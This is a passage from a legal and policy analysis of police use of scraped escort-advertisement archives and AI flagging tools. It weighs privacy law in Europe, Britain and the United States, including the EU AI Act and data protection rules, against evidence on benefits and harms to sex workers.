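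In the example of the six advertisements linked to Mia, the detective would probably need no authorisation to search once for her phone number. If he then checks her pages every day for a month and records where she goes, he would probably need one under the code. If he messages her while posing as a client, he may need a separate authorisation under the rules for undercover sources, because he is forming a relationship with her for a covert purpose.

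The scheme is poorly suited to copying the whole site. In one example, the code advises that police need no authorisation under the Act to monitor the internet generally for trends or possible signs of crime, outside any specific investigation. They should consider seeking authorisation if they decide to follow individuals found this way. The duty to consider it therefore arises when officers focus on someone, although the earlier monitoring covers far more people. The directed-surveillance rules may never apply to a woman whose pages stay in the archive for years if no officer selects her.

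Article 8, through the Human Rights Act 1998, and data protection law still protect a person whose advertisement is public. The Court of Appeal gave some idea of what that protection requires in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to live facial recognition in Cardiff. It accepted that police did not need a new statute to trial the technology, but found that their policies left individual officers too much freedom to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. A force that scrapes whichever sites its supplier covers, and searches them for anyone who interests its officers, would be open to similar criticism.

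### The Fourth Amendment before 2026

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. If police conduct is not a "search", the Amendment does not require a warrant, a reason or a limit. Since *Katz v. United States* in 1967, the main test for a search has been whether the government intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. The same decision held that the Amendment does not protect what a person knowingly exposes to the public, so opening an escort advertisement on an unrestricted website is not a search.

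Two later rulings extended the exclusion to information that people give to a business, a rule known as the third-party doctrine. In *United States v. Miller* (1976) the Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, and in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) it held the same for the numbers a person dials. The Court reasoned that customers accept the risk that the bank or telephone company will pass the information on.

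Tracking technology made both exclusions harder to defend. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Court allowed police to follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone could have seen the car on the road. But in *United States v. Jones* (2012), where police had attached a GPS device to a car, five justices agreed that long tracking invades a reasonable expectation of privacy even when every journey takes place in public. People had relied on police being unable to follow everyone all the time. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court applied this reasoning to seven days of phone company records showing roughly where a suspect's phone had been. It refused to extend the third-party doctrine to them because they revealed so much and because nobody can live an ordinary life without producing them. It left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would also count as a search.

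### What *Chatrie* decided

The answer came on 29 June 2026, in the case of Okello Chatrie. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000, and police could not identify a suspect from witnesses or cameras. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to provide data on every phone that its Location History service had recorded within 150 metres of the credit union around the time of the robbery. Google first produced anonymous data for 19 users. The officers narrowed these to nine, received two hours of movements for each, and then asked for three names, one of which was Chatrie's.

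In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police had conducted a search, even though the data they obtained covered only two hours and was held by a company. The vote was six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for a majority of five, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for other reasons. The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the court of appeals, which may also consider whether prosecutors can use the evidence because the officers relied on the warrant in good faith.

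Parts of the Court's reasoning apply well to an archive of advertisements. The Court worried about databases that let police go back in time and reconstruct the movements of people who were not suspects when the data was recorded. Using only a small extract did not solve the problem, because officers could choose any hours they liked from a record of everything. A detective who enters a new suspect's number and receives five years of deleted advertisements has a similar power. The Court also repeated a warning from *Jones* that even brief monitoring can expose a person's sexual associations.

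Other parts of the decision strongly support the opposite conclusion. The Court stressed that phone users do not "share" their location in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it, but an advertiser posts information for that purpose. The Court also called it crucial to *Knotts* that the car stayed on public roads, whereas a phone goes with its owner into homes and clinics. An advertisement on an open website looks much more like the car. It may name a city and the days when someone is available, but it does not log the advertiser's position every two minutes.

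*Chatrie* makes the mosaic argument harder to sustain. The Court rejected the idea that Fourth Amendment protection begins only when an intrusion "goes too far", and held that the quantity of information does not determine whether there has been a search. A government lawyer could therefore argue that if reading one public advertisement is not a search, reading a million is not a search either. To resist this, a challenger would have to argue that a linked archive differs in kind from the individual advertisements in it, as a phone's complete location history differs from a glimpse of its owner in the street.

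Commentators disagree about how far the *Chatrie* ruling limits surveillance in public. According to TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, it confirms that people do not lose a reasonable expectation of privacy by being in public. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026) are more cautious in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, noting that the passage about public roads could limit the ruling when police use licence-plate readers, drones or facial recognition, though they think such a distinction would be illogical. An appeals court had already gone further in 2021, when it held in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* that police conducted a search by using daily aerial photographs of most of the city to trace people's movements. That is probably the most useful precedent for someone challenging a scraped archive, although the people photographed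 in that case had not advertised themselves publicly.

Under current case law, copying public advertisements is probably not a search. The argument for treating it as one is stronger when police use the archive to match a face to a legal name or to trace one woman's travel over several years. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either practice.

If searching an archive of advertisements legally counted as a search, a warrant could hardly authorise routine flagging. To issue a warrant, a magistrate needs probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will turn up evidence of a crime, and a particular description of what police will search. The geofence warrant in *Chatrie* began with a robbery, whereas police use flagging software to look for crimes that nobody has reported, among advertisers whom nobody suspects. Justice Jackson wrote separately in that case that the later steps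 of the warrant were invalid because the officers chose for themselves which users to examine more closely. An analyst who chose among flagged pages would then face the same objection.

The person with the best privacy claim is also unlikely to bring it. Fourth Amendment claims usually come from defendants asking a court to exclude evidence, and defendants can rely only on their own rights. A man accused of trafficking Mia published the advertisements so that people would read them, and he cannot object on her behalf that police copied her photograph. Mia and the thousands of sex workers whose pages the same program saved will probably not be defendants.

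### When a company collects and police buy access

Police who use Traffic Jam or Spotlight usually search an archive that a company or charity has already built. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and not private parties, so Marinus can copy a website without a warrant, as any other business can.

A private body that searches on behalf of the government becomes its agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies. Courts commonly ask whether officials encouraged or directed the search and whether the private party meant to help them. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children was a governmental body, or at least the government's agent, when it opened a suspect's email and attachments. The court relied on the centre's special legal duties and powers, which an ordinary supplier does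 not have. A company that sells a ready-made archive to many customers is less likely to be treated as an agent than one that starts copying a new site because a detective asked it to. But even an agent does not conduct a search if it only reads what anyone may read.

*Chatrie* concerned data that police had demanded under a warrant, and the Court did not address data that police buy. Laperruque and Ringrose argue that payment should make no difference, because if people keep their privacy in location data that an app passes to a company, the company should not be able to sell that privacy. They expect agencies to keep buying such data, partly because the purchases are secret and so rarely come before a court. They urge Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act.

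Their argument is stronger for location data than for escort advertisements. A flashlight app that tracks its users' movements sells data they never meant to publish. Marinus copies pages that were open to everyone, so buying access adds little to what police could have done themselves. But it gives a small force that could never have run its own crawler immediate access to a national archive, including pages that disappeared long before the force had any reason to look.

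In Europe, using a supplier is a weaker defence. Police who search a bought archive and save the results are storing and using personal information, which engages Article 8 regardless of who first copied the advertisements. The state may also be responsible for what the private party does. In *M.M. v. the Netherlands* (2003), police had suggested that a woman record her telephone calls with a lawyer and had fitted the recorder for her, and the Strasbourg court held the state responsible for the recording. Under the British code, police may still need an authorisation for directed surveillance when a third party searches the internet for them or when they use a search tool.

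### What website terms settle

Many websites forbid scraping in their terms of use, which are a contract. A company that breaks them may owe damages or lose its account. In the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a firm that copied public profiles, a US appeals court concluded in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone is probably not unauthorised access under the federal computer crime statute, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The computer crime statute also exempts lawfully authorised investigations by law enforcement agencies.

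A website's terms do not decide whether police have invaded anyone's privacy. In *Byrd v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court held that a man driving a rented car could object to a search even though the rental agreement did not list him as a driver. Private terms can be relevant to what people expect, but they do not determine people's constitutional rights. A ban on scraping therefore does not make a public page private, and a clause allowing the site to share everything with police does not remove Article 8 protection. Such a clause carries even less weight against a woman who never opened the account or saw the terms.

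A technical barrier matters more than a clause in a site's terms of use. If a site shows its pages only to members with a password, an advertiser can reasonably expect a smaller audience. Police who create a false account to get in also go beyond what an ordinary visitor does, and in Britain they would have to consider whether the visit had become covert surveillance.

### One page, one advertiser, one whole site

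A detective may do all three in one afternoon with the same search box, but the law treats them differently.

| | Reading one advertisement | Following one advertiser | Copying a whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | Probably no interference if police keep no record | An interference once police systematically record what they find; they need a clear legal basis and a reason tied to that person | An interference with many people whom nobody suspects; published limits and supervision matter most here |
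| British directed-surveillance rules | Authorisation unlikely to be necessary | Police should consider an authorisation | Often outside the rules until police select someone to follow |
| Fourth Amendment | Not a search | Probably not a search if police use only open pages; less certain if they reconstruct years of movements or identify a face | Probably not a search on present cases, but the Supreme Court has not decided |
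| Buying access from a company | Makes almost no difference | Does not remove European duties; undecided by the US Supreme Court | Gives police a past archive they could not have built; the legal position is otherwise as for following one advertiser |

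## What data protection law and the EU AI Act require

The right to private life constrains a European police force when it saves Mia's advertisement. Data protection law also regulates what officers do with the record from then on, and the EU's AI Act regulates some of the software they use to analyse it.

### Which law applies to whom

A copy of a web page can fall under different rules depending on who holds it. Police and prosecutors who handle personal data to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime must follow the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/680* (2016), known as the Law Enforcement Directive. Universities, companies and charities that handle personal data for their own purposes come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, so a phone number or photograph counts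 even if the name "Mia" is invented.

A software supplier may be a processor or a controller. If it only runs searches on a force's instructions, it is a "processor" under the Directive, and the force must have a written contract that limits it to those instructions and requires it to delete or return the data when the service ends. A supplier that decides for itself what to collect and why is a "controller", with full legal responsibility. A company that chose which websites to collect from and built its archive before any force subscribed is probably a controller for the archive, even if it is a processor for a particular force's searches.

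Article 10 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), the GDPR, allows a private body to process data about criminal offences only under the control of official authority or where the law authorises it with safeguards. A company that stores "probable trafficker" beside a phone number therefore cannot justify doing so by customer demand alone. An American company may also be covered, because the GDPR applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The Dutch data protection authority relied on that rule in 2024 when it fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €30.5 million.

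Most published guidance on authorship software assumes that the GDPR applies. *Responsible Guidelines for Authorship Attribution Tasks in NLP* (2025), the Maastricht framework, covers privacy, fairness, transparency and societal impact, and applies its advice to a study that links possible traffickers. Developers can use it, but police cannot rely on it to set out their own duties. Under the GDPR, a researcher may rely on consent or on special rules for research, and a company may sometimes rely on its legitimate interests. Police may process data only where a task makes it necessary and a law sets out the objectives, the data and the purposes of the processing. They also have duties that the GDPR does not impose, such as distinguishing suspects' data from victims' data. Because these police rules come from a directive, which takes effect through national legislation, German and Dutch forces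 have to look up different statutes.

### The Directive applied to an advertisement database

**Purpose and quantity (Articles 4 and 20).** Police must collect data for a specified purpose and take no more than that purpose needs. "Finding trafficking victims on these three sites" is specific enough to check whether the data collected were needed, whereas "intelligence" would justify keeping anything. If the software flags advertisements by their text, the force must explain why it also saves every photograph. Article 20 requires the system's default settings to limit how much data it collects, how long it keeps them and who can open them.

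Using the data for another purpose needs its own justification. In a 2022 Bulgarian case, the authorities had collected a man's data when they thought he was a victim, and then used it to prosecute him. The EU Court of Justice treated the prosecution as a new purpose, which required legal authority and a separate finding that the use was necessary and proportionate. Police who collected Mia's advertisements to find victims would have to make the same finding before using them to prosecute her. Giving the advertisements to an immigration office for an administrative decision would usually fall outside the Directive's purposes, and Article 9 allows that only if another law authorises it.

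Article 6 requires police to distinguish, as far as possible, between suspects, convicted people, victims or possible victims, and others such as witnesses and associates. An advertisement database is hard to sort this way. The man who posts an advertisement and the woman in the photograph may belong in different categories, but one phone number links them to the same record. Most independent sex workers in the database fit none of the listed categories, because nobody has any reason to connect them with a crime. The list is illustrative, so a force can add a category for people about whom it knows nothing adverse. It probably should, because otherwise an officer searching the database is liable to see everyone in it as a suspect or a victim.

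**Facts and assessments (Article 7).** A record that an advertisement displayed a certain number on 3 March is a fact, while a score of 0.8 for its resemblance to Lena's advertisement, or a rating of high trafficking risk, is an assessment. The database should store facts and assessments separately and label each. When one force sends data to another, it must as far as possible include what the recipient needs to judge the data's accuracy, completeness and reliability. For a style match, that would mean the false match rate and the number of advertisers the software compared.

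**Time limits (Article 5).** National law must set time limits for deletion or for a periodic review of whether police still need the data. This conflicts with how investigators use these tools, because they value an archive for the advertisements that have disappeared from the web. A force could keep the pages in an open investigation for years and delete unflagged pages after weeks. If it wants to keep everything, it has to show why the unflagged pages remain useful.

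**Automated decisions (Article 11).** Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, or significantly affects them, solely by automated means, unless a law allows it and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. Having an analyst read each flag before anyone acts seems to satisfy this rule. But in the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, under the equivalent GDPR provision, the Court held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. Some British officers in the Traffic Jam trial felt obliged to act on scores they did not fully understand. If officers elsewhere routinely did the same, human review might not be enough.

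Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data, including ethnic origin. This is a problem for one of the few indicators supported by evidence. Lugo-Graulich's study found that advertisements stating a woman's ethnicity were more likely to involve trafficking in her sample, so a developer has a statistical reason to add points for "exotic Latina". Police using the score would then disproportionately investigate Latina sex workers, perhaps nearly all of whom had not been trafficked. A program that counted any mention of ethnicity equally would be easier to defend than one that gave particular ethnicities more weight, but it could still affect some groups more than others, because advertisers may not mention every ethnicity equally often.

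**Records and checks (Articles 24, 25, 27 and 28).** The system must log each time someone collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases data. For consultations and disclosures, the log must show the reason and time and, as far as possible, who was responsible. An auditor could use it to ask why an officer repeatedly looked up the same sex worker. Before starting processing that is likely to create a high risk, the force must assess its effects on people's rights. If the force is creating a new filing system, it must also consult the data protection authority when the risk would be high without countermeasures or the type of processing is itself high-risk. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has six weeks to respond in writing and may take another month.

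Mia has the right to ask whether police hold data about her and to have mistakes corrected. Police may refuse to tell her if an answer would harm an investigation, and may also withhold the fact that they have refused. She can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf. These rights would help her little, because she is unlikely to know that the database exists.

### What "strictly necessary" means

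Article 10 of the Directive gives extra protection to data about a person's sex life, sexual orientation, health or ethnic origin, and to biometric data that police process to identify someone uniquely. An escort advertisement may contain several of these kinds of data. The EU Court of Justice confirmed in the *Russmedia* case in December 2025 that an advertisement offering a woman's sexual services counts as sensitive data, even if the claim about her is false. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), this holds even where the advertisement reveals the information only indirectly.

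Under the Directive, police may process sensitive data only if the processing is strictly necessary and has appropriate safeguards, and only if a law authorises it, it protects somebody's vital interests, or the person has manifestly made the data public. Under the GDPR, manifest publication by itself lifts the ban on processing sensitive data, although the controller still needs an ordinary legal basis. Police must also show strict necessity, so they can never justify the processing solely on the ground that the person put the data online.

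The Court explained strict necessity in a series of Bulgarian cases. In the first, *V.S.*, decided in January 2023, police wanted photographs, fingerprints and a DNA sample from a woman accused of taking part in a tax-fraud organisation. Bulgarian law required this of everyone accused of an intentional offence that the state prosecutes. The Court held that the Directive rules out such systematic collection if the authority does not have to show that it needs the data for its specific objectives and could not achieve them by less intrusive means. An accusation alone was not enough, because an intentional offence can be minor or have no connection with other crimes that biometric data might help to solve. In November 2024 the Court added that the police themselves must assess strict necessity, and that if they have not, a judge cannot do it for them later.

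Another ruling, in January 2024, concerned data storage. Bulgarian police could keep a man's biometric and genetic data until he died, even though he had completed his sentence for false testimony and his conviction had been legally expunged. The Court found this incompatible with the Directive because the law did not require periodic review and gave him no right to have the data erased once they were no longer needed.

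These rulings are difficult for any police force that copies a whole escort site. The woman in *V.S.* was at least accused of a crime, while most people on the site are not suspected of anything. The police can reasonably reply that they took nothing from anyone's body, and that they cannot know which of 60,000 advertisements shows a captive without reading all of them. As I understand the Court's test, this reply justifies reading everything once but is a much weaker reason for keeping everything.

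If a force used the invented program that flagged 5,850 of 100,000 advertisements and immediately deleted the other 94,150, it would remove many innocent people from its files, but also the 100 victims the program missed. Keeping the unflagged advertisements for a short period would allow the force to identify some of those victims from a later phone number or missing-person report. The force would have to justify the length of that period with evidence, such as how often old unflagged pages have helped a case.

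### When a trafficker posted the advertisement

The exception for public data covers only what "the data subject", the person the information is about, has manifestly made public. An advertisement for Mia's sexual services contains data about her sex life, so if a trafficker posted it, the exception does not apply, however many people have seen the page.

In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court read the same words in the GDPR narrowly, requiring that the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to the general public. A victim who types the advertisement herself under threat performs the action, but it would be perverse to treat it as her free choice.

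*Russmedia* shows how little a public page may reveal about who published it. According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an unidentified person posted an advertisement in August 2018 that presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number, without her consent. The website removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) requires the operator of an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, and then to check that the advertiser is the person shown or has that person's explicit consent. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends to other kinds of platform, but a site that carries sexual advertisements is close to the facts of that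 case.

The ruling binds websites under the GDPR and gives police no new powers. If sites comply, an identity check may show that the woman in the picture opened the account, but it will not show whether someone made her do it.

A police force that collects advertisements in bulk cannot know which of them the exception for data people have made public themselves covers. The claim that the advertised person made an advertisement public also weakens as the signs that someone else controls it grow stronger. Police cannot sensibly rely on her free choice to publish if they flagged the page because they doubt she had one.

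If an independent sex worker posts her own page, the exception may cover what the page contains, but probably not everything software can infer from it. In 2024 the Court ruled in the case of Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had mentioned his homosexuality at a public panel discussion. It accepted that he might have made that fact manifestly public, but held that this did not entitle Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation obtained elsewhere. By analogy, a woman who advertises under a working name has not thereby made public that the page is linked to her legal name or to an advertisement she deleted three years ago.

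Of the other two grounds, protecting vital interests is a good basis for searching for a particular missing child but a poor one for permanently storing everyone's advertisements. For routine collection, police therefore need a national law that authorises the use of sensitive data, and that use must also be strictly necessary.

### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their intended use, and its first bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits systems that predict the risk of a person committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. The ban exempts software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

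A program that flags a page because it resembles pages from trafficking cases probably falls outside the ban, since it assesses a page and not a person. A program that uses only nationality, travel and writing style to estimate an 85% chance that the holder of a phone number is a trafficker comes much closer to the ban. If a victim had already identified that number to police and bank records showed her earnings going to its holder, the same program would be supporting a suspicion based on facts. Vendors therefore take a legal risk when they describe a score for advertisements as a score for people.

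Article 5(1)(e) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial-recognition databases by untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or security cameras. Escort-advertisement tools are more likely to fall under this ban than under the one on predicting crime. A supplier that saves every photograph on 20 escort sites and lets customers search them by face seems to do what the provision describes. The Commission's February 2025 guidance on prohibited practices uses "targeted" for scraping that looks for specific individuals or a predefined group, such as a set of victims. The supplier could argue that its scraping is targeted because it covers only one kind of website, but treating everyone who advertises sexual services as a predefined group would be a very broad reading of the guidance, and no ruling of the Court settles the point.

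The ban concerns how a facial-recognition database is built. Police who compare a missing girl's photograph with new advertisements and keep only possible matches have a much stronger argument that they comply than police who index every face in advance. An archive of photographs that nobody can search by face is not a facial-recognition database, although a software update that added face search could make it one.

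### Which uses count as high-risk

The Act permits other sensitive uses but classifies them as high-risk, so they must meet requirements for data quality, testing, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the categories to examples, including software that police use to flag sex-industry advertisements likely to involve trafficking.

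| Use | Treatment in the draft | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging advertisements for trafficking | Outside the category for evaluating the reliability of evidence | Whether the flag also profiles the people in the advertisement |
| Scoring how likely a person is to be trafficked in future | High-risk, with no exemption | Whether a tool that looks for present victims also predicts future ones |
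| Linking crime reports into a possible series | Outside the profiling category | Whether linking advertisements is similar enough |
| Searching for an unknown person by face in a reference database | High-risk remote biometric identification | Little, if the software tries to establish who the person is |
| Locating a photograph from its background | Not biometric identification | Little, if it uses no biometric data |

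The example in the first row establishes only that flagging does not evaluate evidence, though a supplier could easily read more into it. Elsewhere, the draft treats a system as high-risk if police use it to profile people during an investigation, including to identify possible victims as well as suspects. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as behaviour or movements. It is difficult to score an advertisement that presents one woman, with her photograph and phone number, without evaluating her situation.

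The supplier can reasonably argue that flagging advertisements is not high-risk. The draft describes the software as identifying and filtering content. It also leaves systems that detect suspicious bank transactions outside the profiling category, unless they use names or other personal details to build individual profiles. And it warns that another high-risk category might apply in a nearby example about sorting images of child sexual abuse, but gives no such warning in the example about advertisements. Still, the lack of a warning is weak grounds for an exemption, and most of the data these tools process is personal. A cautious buyer should assume that flagging is high-risk until the Commission or a court says otherwise.

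Adding a human reviewer or dividing the product into modules, two common ways of avoiding the classification, would probably fail. A reviewer does not change what the software is for, and the draft gives human review no effect on the category. Modules do not avoid the classification if their combined output influences a decision about a person. Software that only removes duplicates or converts pages into tables can be exempt as a narrow procedural task, but the draft does not extend this exemption to systems that score or rank the material. A system that profiles people can never use these exemptions.

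Police also need authorisation to search stored images for the face of a particular suspect or convicted person. It must come from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. The requirement does not cover the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to an offence, or a search for a missing person.

### Is writing style biometric data?

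A fingerprint is biometric, unlike a phone number, but style is harder to classify because it comes from a person's habits. The Directive defines biometric data as the result of specific technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allows or confirms someone's unique identification. The AI Act's definition is broader because it does not require unique identification.

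The European Commission's draft describes behavioural biometrics in terms of movement and motor skills, such as gait, voice and the rhythm of typing. Under the draft, software that infers emotion from keystrokes uses biometric data, but software that infers it from typed text, including by stylometry (the measurement of writing style), does not. This suggests that the text of escort advertisements is not biometric data, although the draft's example concerns the tone of an article, not its author's identity. Nini and colleagues call grammar a behavioural biometric in the title of their paper, and a court might accept that choosing words is as much a behaviour as pressing keys.

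Writing style is probably not biometric data at present. Under the Directive, it would have to identify someone uniquely, and a likelihood ratio of 77 from two short texts falls far short of that. The classification matters more on hidden drug markets, where an advertisement for pills may contain no other sensitive data, than for escort advertisements, whose content about sex life already triggers the strict necessity test.

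### Dates that changed in July 2026

The high-risk duties for police systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. They now begin on 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. The Law Enforcement Directive and the bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on untargeted face scraping remain in force.

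The European Commission published its draft on classification on 19 May 2026, and the law firm Gowling WLG still described it as a draft when reporting the postponement. A police force that signs a five-year contract now will be using the software after the duties begin, so it should ask for the test results and documentation at the start.

The amendment also extends the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to organisations that use high-risk systems. Previously it covered only providers. A police force could therefore use data identifying who is a migrant, which it needs in order to check whether its flags are wrong more often for migrants.

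### The United Kingdom

Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which Parliament passed to implement the Directive, still binds British police, although the EU AI Act does not. Like the Directive, it distinguishes between suspects, victims and others, and applies a strict necessity test to sensitive data. Without consent, police must also meet one of several listed conditions and keep a policy document explaining how they comply. One condition covers safeguarding children and individuals at risk, which suits anti-trafficking work better than the condition for data that people have manifestly made public.

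Britain has since relaxed some of the rules. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more automated decisions, but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data. It also removes the duty to record why an officer consulted or disclosed a record. The log must still show the time and, where possible, the officer's identity, but without a reason an auditor will find it harder to tell whether the officer was investigating a case or just curious.

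A poor impact assessment can make the processing unlawful in Britain too. In *Bridges*, the facial-recognition case, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's assessment deficient because it was based on the mistaken assumption that the force had dealt adequately with the right to private life. A force that copies its supplier's assessment would risk a similar finding.

### Privacy in the Maastricht datasets

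The Maastricht researchers had to make many of these choices on a small scale. The advertisements they studied came from American cities, but the GDPR applies to a Dutch university's work wherever the people in the data live. In IDTraffickers, they masked contact details but not names or places. In MATCHED, they left faces unblurred so that the models could learn from the style of the whole photograph. Other researchers have to apply for access to the data.

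Masking makes it harder for a casual reader to identify people but does not make the advertisements anonymous. Anyone who holds another copy of the Backpage archive can search for a distinctive sentence and recover the original page with its phone number. Police and commercial suppliers are among those most likely to have one. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that whether pseudonymised data are personal can depend on whether the recipient could reasonably identify the people concerned, so the same masked text might be personal data for a police force but not for a linguist.

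Using the photographs is more questionable. Anyone who knows a woman can identify her from her face, and a file of tens of thousands of images creates many chances for that. Training on images as well as text improved text searches only a little. Much of that gain may have come from rooms, poses and clothing, which would remain visible if the researchers blurred only the faces. To justify leaving the faces visible, the researchers would need to compare models trained on blurred and unblurred versions of the same pictures.

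Controlled access is a sensible precaution, provided that somebody checks what applicants do with the data. The name IDTraffickers creates a different risk, which controlling access cannot remove. It describes thousands of groups of advertisements whose authors nobody has shown to be traffickers. Saxena's thesis title calls them "potential" traffickers, and a researcher may remember that qualification. If the labels ever reached a police database, Article 7 would require officers to record them as assessments, and the accuracy principle would require officers to record that the assessment rests on a phone number.

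## Weighing the benefits and harms: the proportionality test

Under human rights and data protection law, police must weigh what a search of advertisements achieves against how it harms the people who are searched. The seriousness of trafficking cannot replace this comparison, because it does not show that a particular tool finds victims. The published evidence on both the benefits and the harms is limited.

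### What the success figures count

Most public figures on how many victims have been found are about Spotlight, the child-protection tool, and come from surveys of its users. Thorn's *Digital Defenders*, a slide presentation, credits it with more than 860 cases, over 300 identified victims (45 of them minors) and 63 identified traffickers. According to a note on the slide, these numbers come from an October 2015 survey with an 8% response rate. The presentation lists 1,865 users, so about 150 people probably responded.

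The numbers changed when others repeated them. A summary of a case study from Connotate, which supplied web-harvesting software for Spotlight, gives similar totals for users and investigations but reports "300 child victims". Both sets of figures probably came from the same survey, in which case someone wrongly reported more than 250 adults as children.

Later totals are much larger. *The Spotlight Tool; A Force for Change*, published by Dressember, a charity that worked with Thorn, reports that in 2019 the tool assisted in over 25,000 cases and helped to identify nearly 5,500 child victims. Dressember regards this as a low estimate because only about 20% of users reported. The true total may be higher, since the other users presumably found some children too. But officers who have found a child have more reason to answer a survey, and two officers working on the same case may both count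 the same child.

"Helped to identify" can also cover very different kinds of help, including help with building a case after the victim has come forward. In one of Dressember's examples, a girl whom a trafficker had moved between states contacted detectives herself. Months later she told them what had happened, and they used Spotlight to piece the case together.

The count of 541 missing-child matches from 2024 is smaller but more reliable, because analysts checked the matches. However, nobody has published how many of those children police would have found without the software.

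Claims about time saved have a similar weakness. Dressember reports a 67% reduction in investigation time, while Thorn describes its own time savings as officers' subjective estimates. Those officers are probably right that using a search box is faster than scrolling through thousands of pages, but easier searching also encourages searches for other purposes. Big Think quotes a Homeland Security investigator who enters every phone number she suspects is connected with "gangs, drugs, or trafficking".

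Prosecutors have a different reason to value these archives. According to the National Institute of Justice, practitioners reported that Backpage had regularly complied with subpoenas but few of the sites that replaced it did, and that prosecutions fell as a result. A supplier's archive can preserve a deleted page but cannot replace the payment and account records that a website could have handed over.

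Some suppliers have nonetheless presented their archives as a substitute. In *This Tech Startup Is Helping the Cops Track Sex Workers Online*, the journalist Melissa Gira Grant (2015) reported that the company Rescue Forensics urged police to "stop sending subpoenas". The company claimed more than 100 agencies as customers, including the Department of Homeland Security. A spokesperson for that department's immigration service said that, as far as they could tell, the agency did not use the software. The company's co-founder refused to demonstrate the software, so Grant could not verify what it did.

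No published independent evaluation appears to compare police who use this software with similar police who do not. The British trial of Traffic Jam comes closest, and its measurable outcomes were "modest" after eight months. In *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach* (2022), Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues also found little data on how well anti-trafficking technology works. They cite earlier research that examined hundreds of such tools and concluded that the tools were failing to address trafficking.

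Comparing the number of recorded cases before and after a police force buys the software would not establish whether the software helped. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026), a researcher who handles victim data for an international organisation says that a change in recorded cases shows only how many people received assistance. That number can rise for other reasons, such as a force hiring more detectives or a charity opening a shelter.

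### What police attention costs

Evidence of harm comes mostly from interviews. Brown (2024), in *Policing sex work online*, interviewed 18 sex workers, one employee of a sex workers' organisation and two academics, most of them in Canada, about software that flags escort advertisements. Twenty of the 21 foresaw risks, 17 did not trust the police, and only four mentioned any benefit. All 21 objected to researchers scraping the advertisements.

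Brown recruited participants through sex workers' organisations and personal networks, and the interviews were largely about tools whose use participants had to imagine. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about sex workers in general. Participants' past experiences are stronger evidence, because they show what can happen once the authorities, or anyone else, know that a person sells sex.

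One woman lost custody of her child after her sex work came out in court. Others feared that their families would reject them or that they would be fired from another job if somebody stole or leaked an archive of advertisements. This kind of harm can also affect people the software never flagged, since the archive contains their advertisements too.

Police operations meant to find victims can harm them too. One participant, Niki (a pseudonym), had survived trafficking and later supported other victims. She described police holding a young woman in jail for hours, with no support, during an operation that was supposed to look only for trafficking. Niki expected the woman to go back to the man who controlled her.

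Migrants also risk deportation. Hayli Millar, a criminologist whom Brown interviewed, explained that Canadian immigration law bars migrants from working in the sex industry, so those whom police find may be deported. This can also destroy a trafficking case. An investigator told Do-Ngoc and Carmel that the authorities deport some victims before anyone has investigated what happened to them. The investigator proposed collecting more indicators, but that would not help victims who have already been deported.

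People can lose their homes when police learn their addresses. In 2016 Amnesty International described how police in Oslo had pressed landlords to evict women who sold sex, in a campaign that officers called Operation Homeless. That campaign involved no software, but a tool that links a face to a phone number and the number to a flat would make such a campaign easier.

Pressure on websites also appears to push people into less safe work. Scoular et al. (2019) describe sex work in the UK moving increasingly into private spaces arranged online. Brown's participants valued the internet because it let them screen clients before meeting them. One feared having to find clients in places where people were drinking, and another had left webcam work for in-person meetings after websites began requiring government identification. Practitioners and sex workers in the National Institute of Justice's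 focus groups reported that much of the trade moved to the street after Backpage closed, although online advertising later recovered somewhat.

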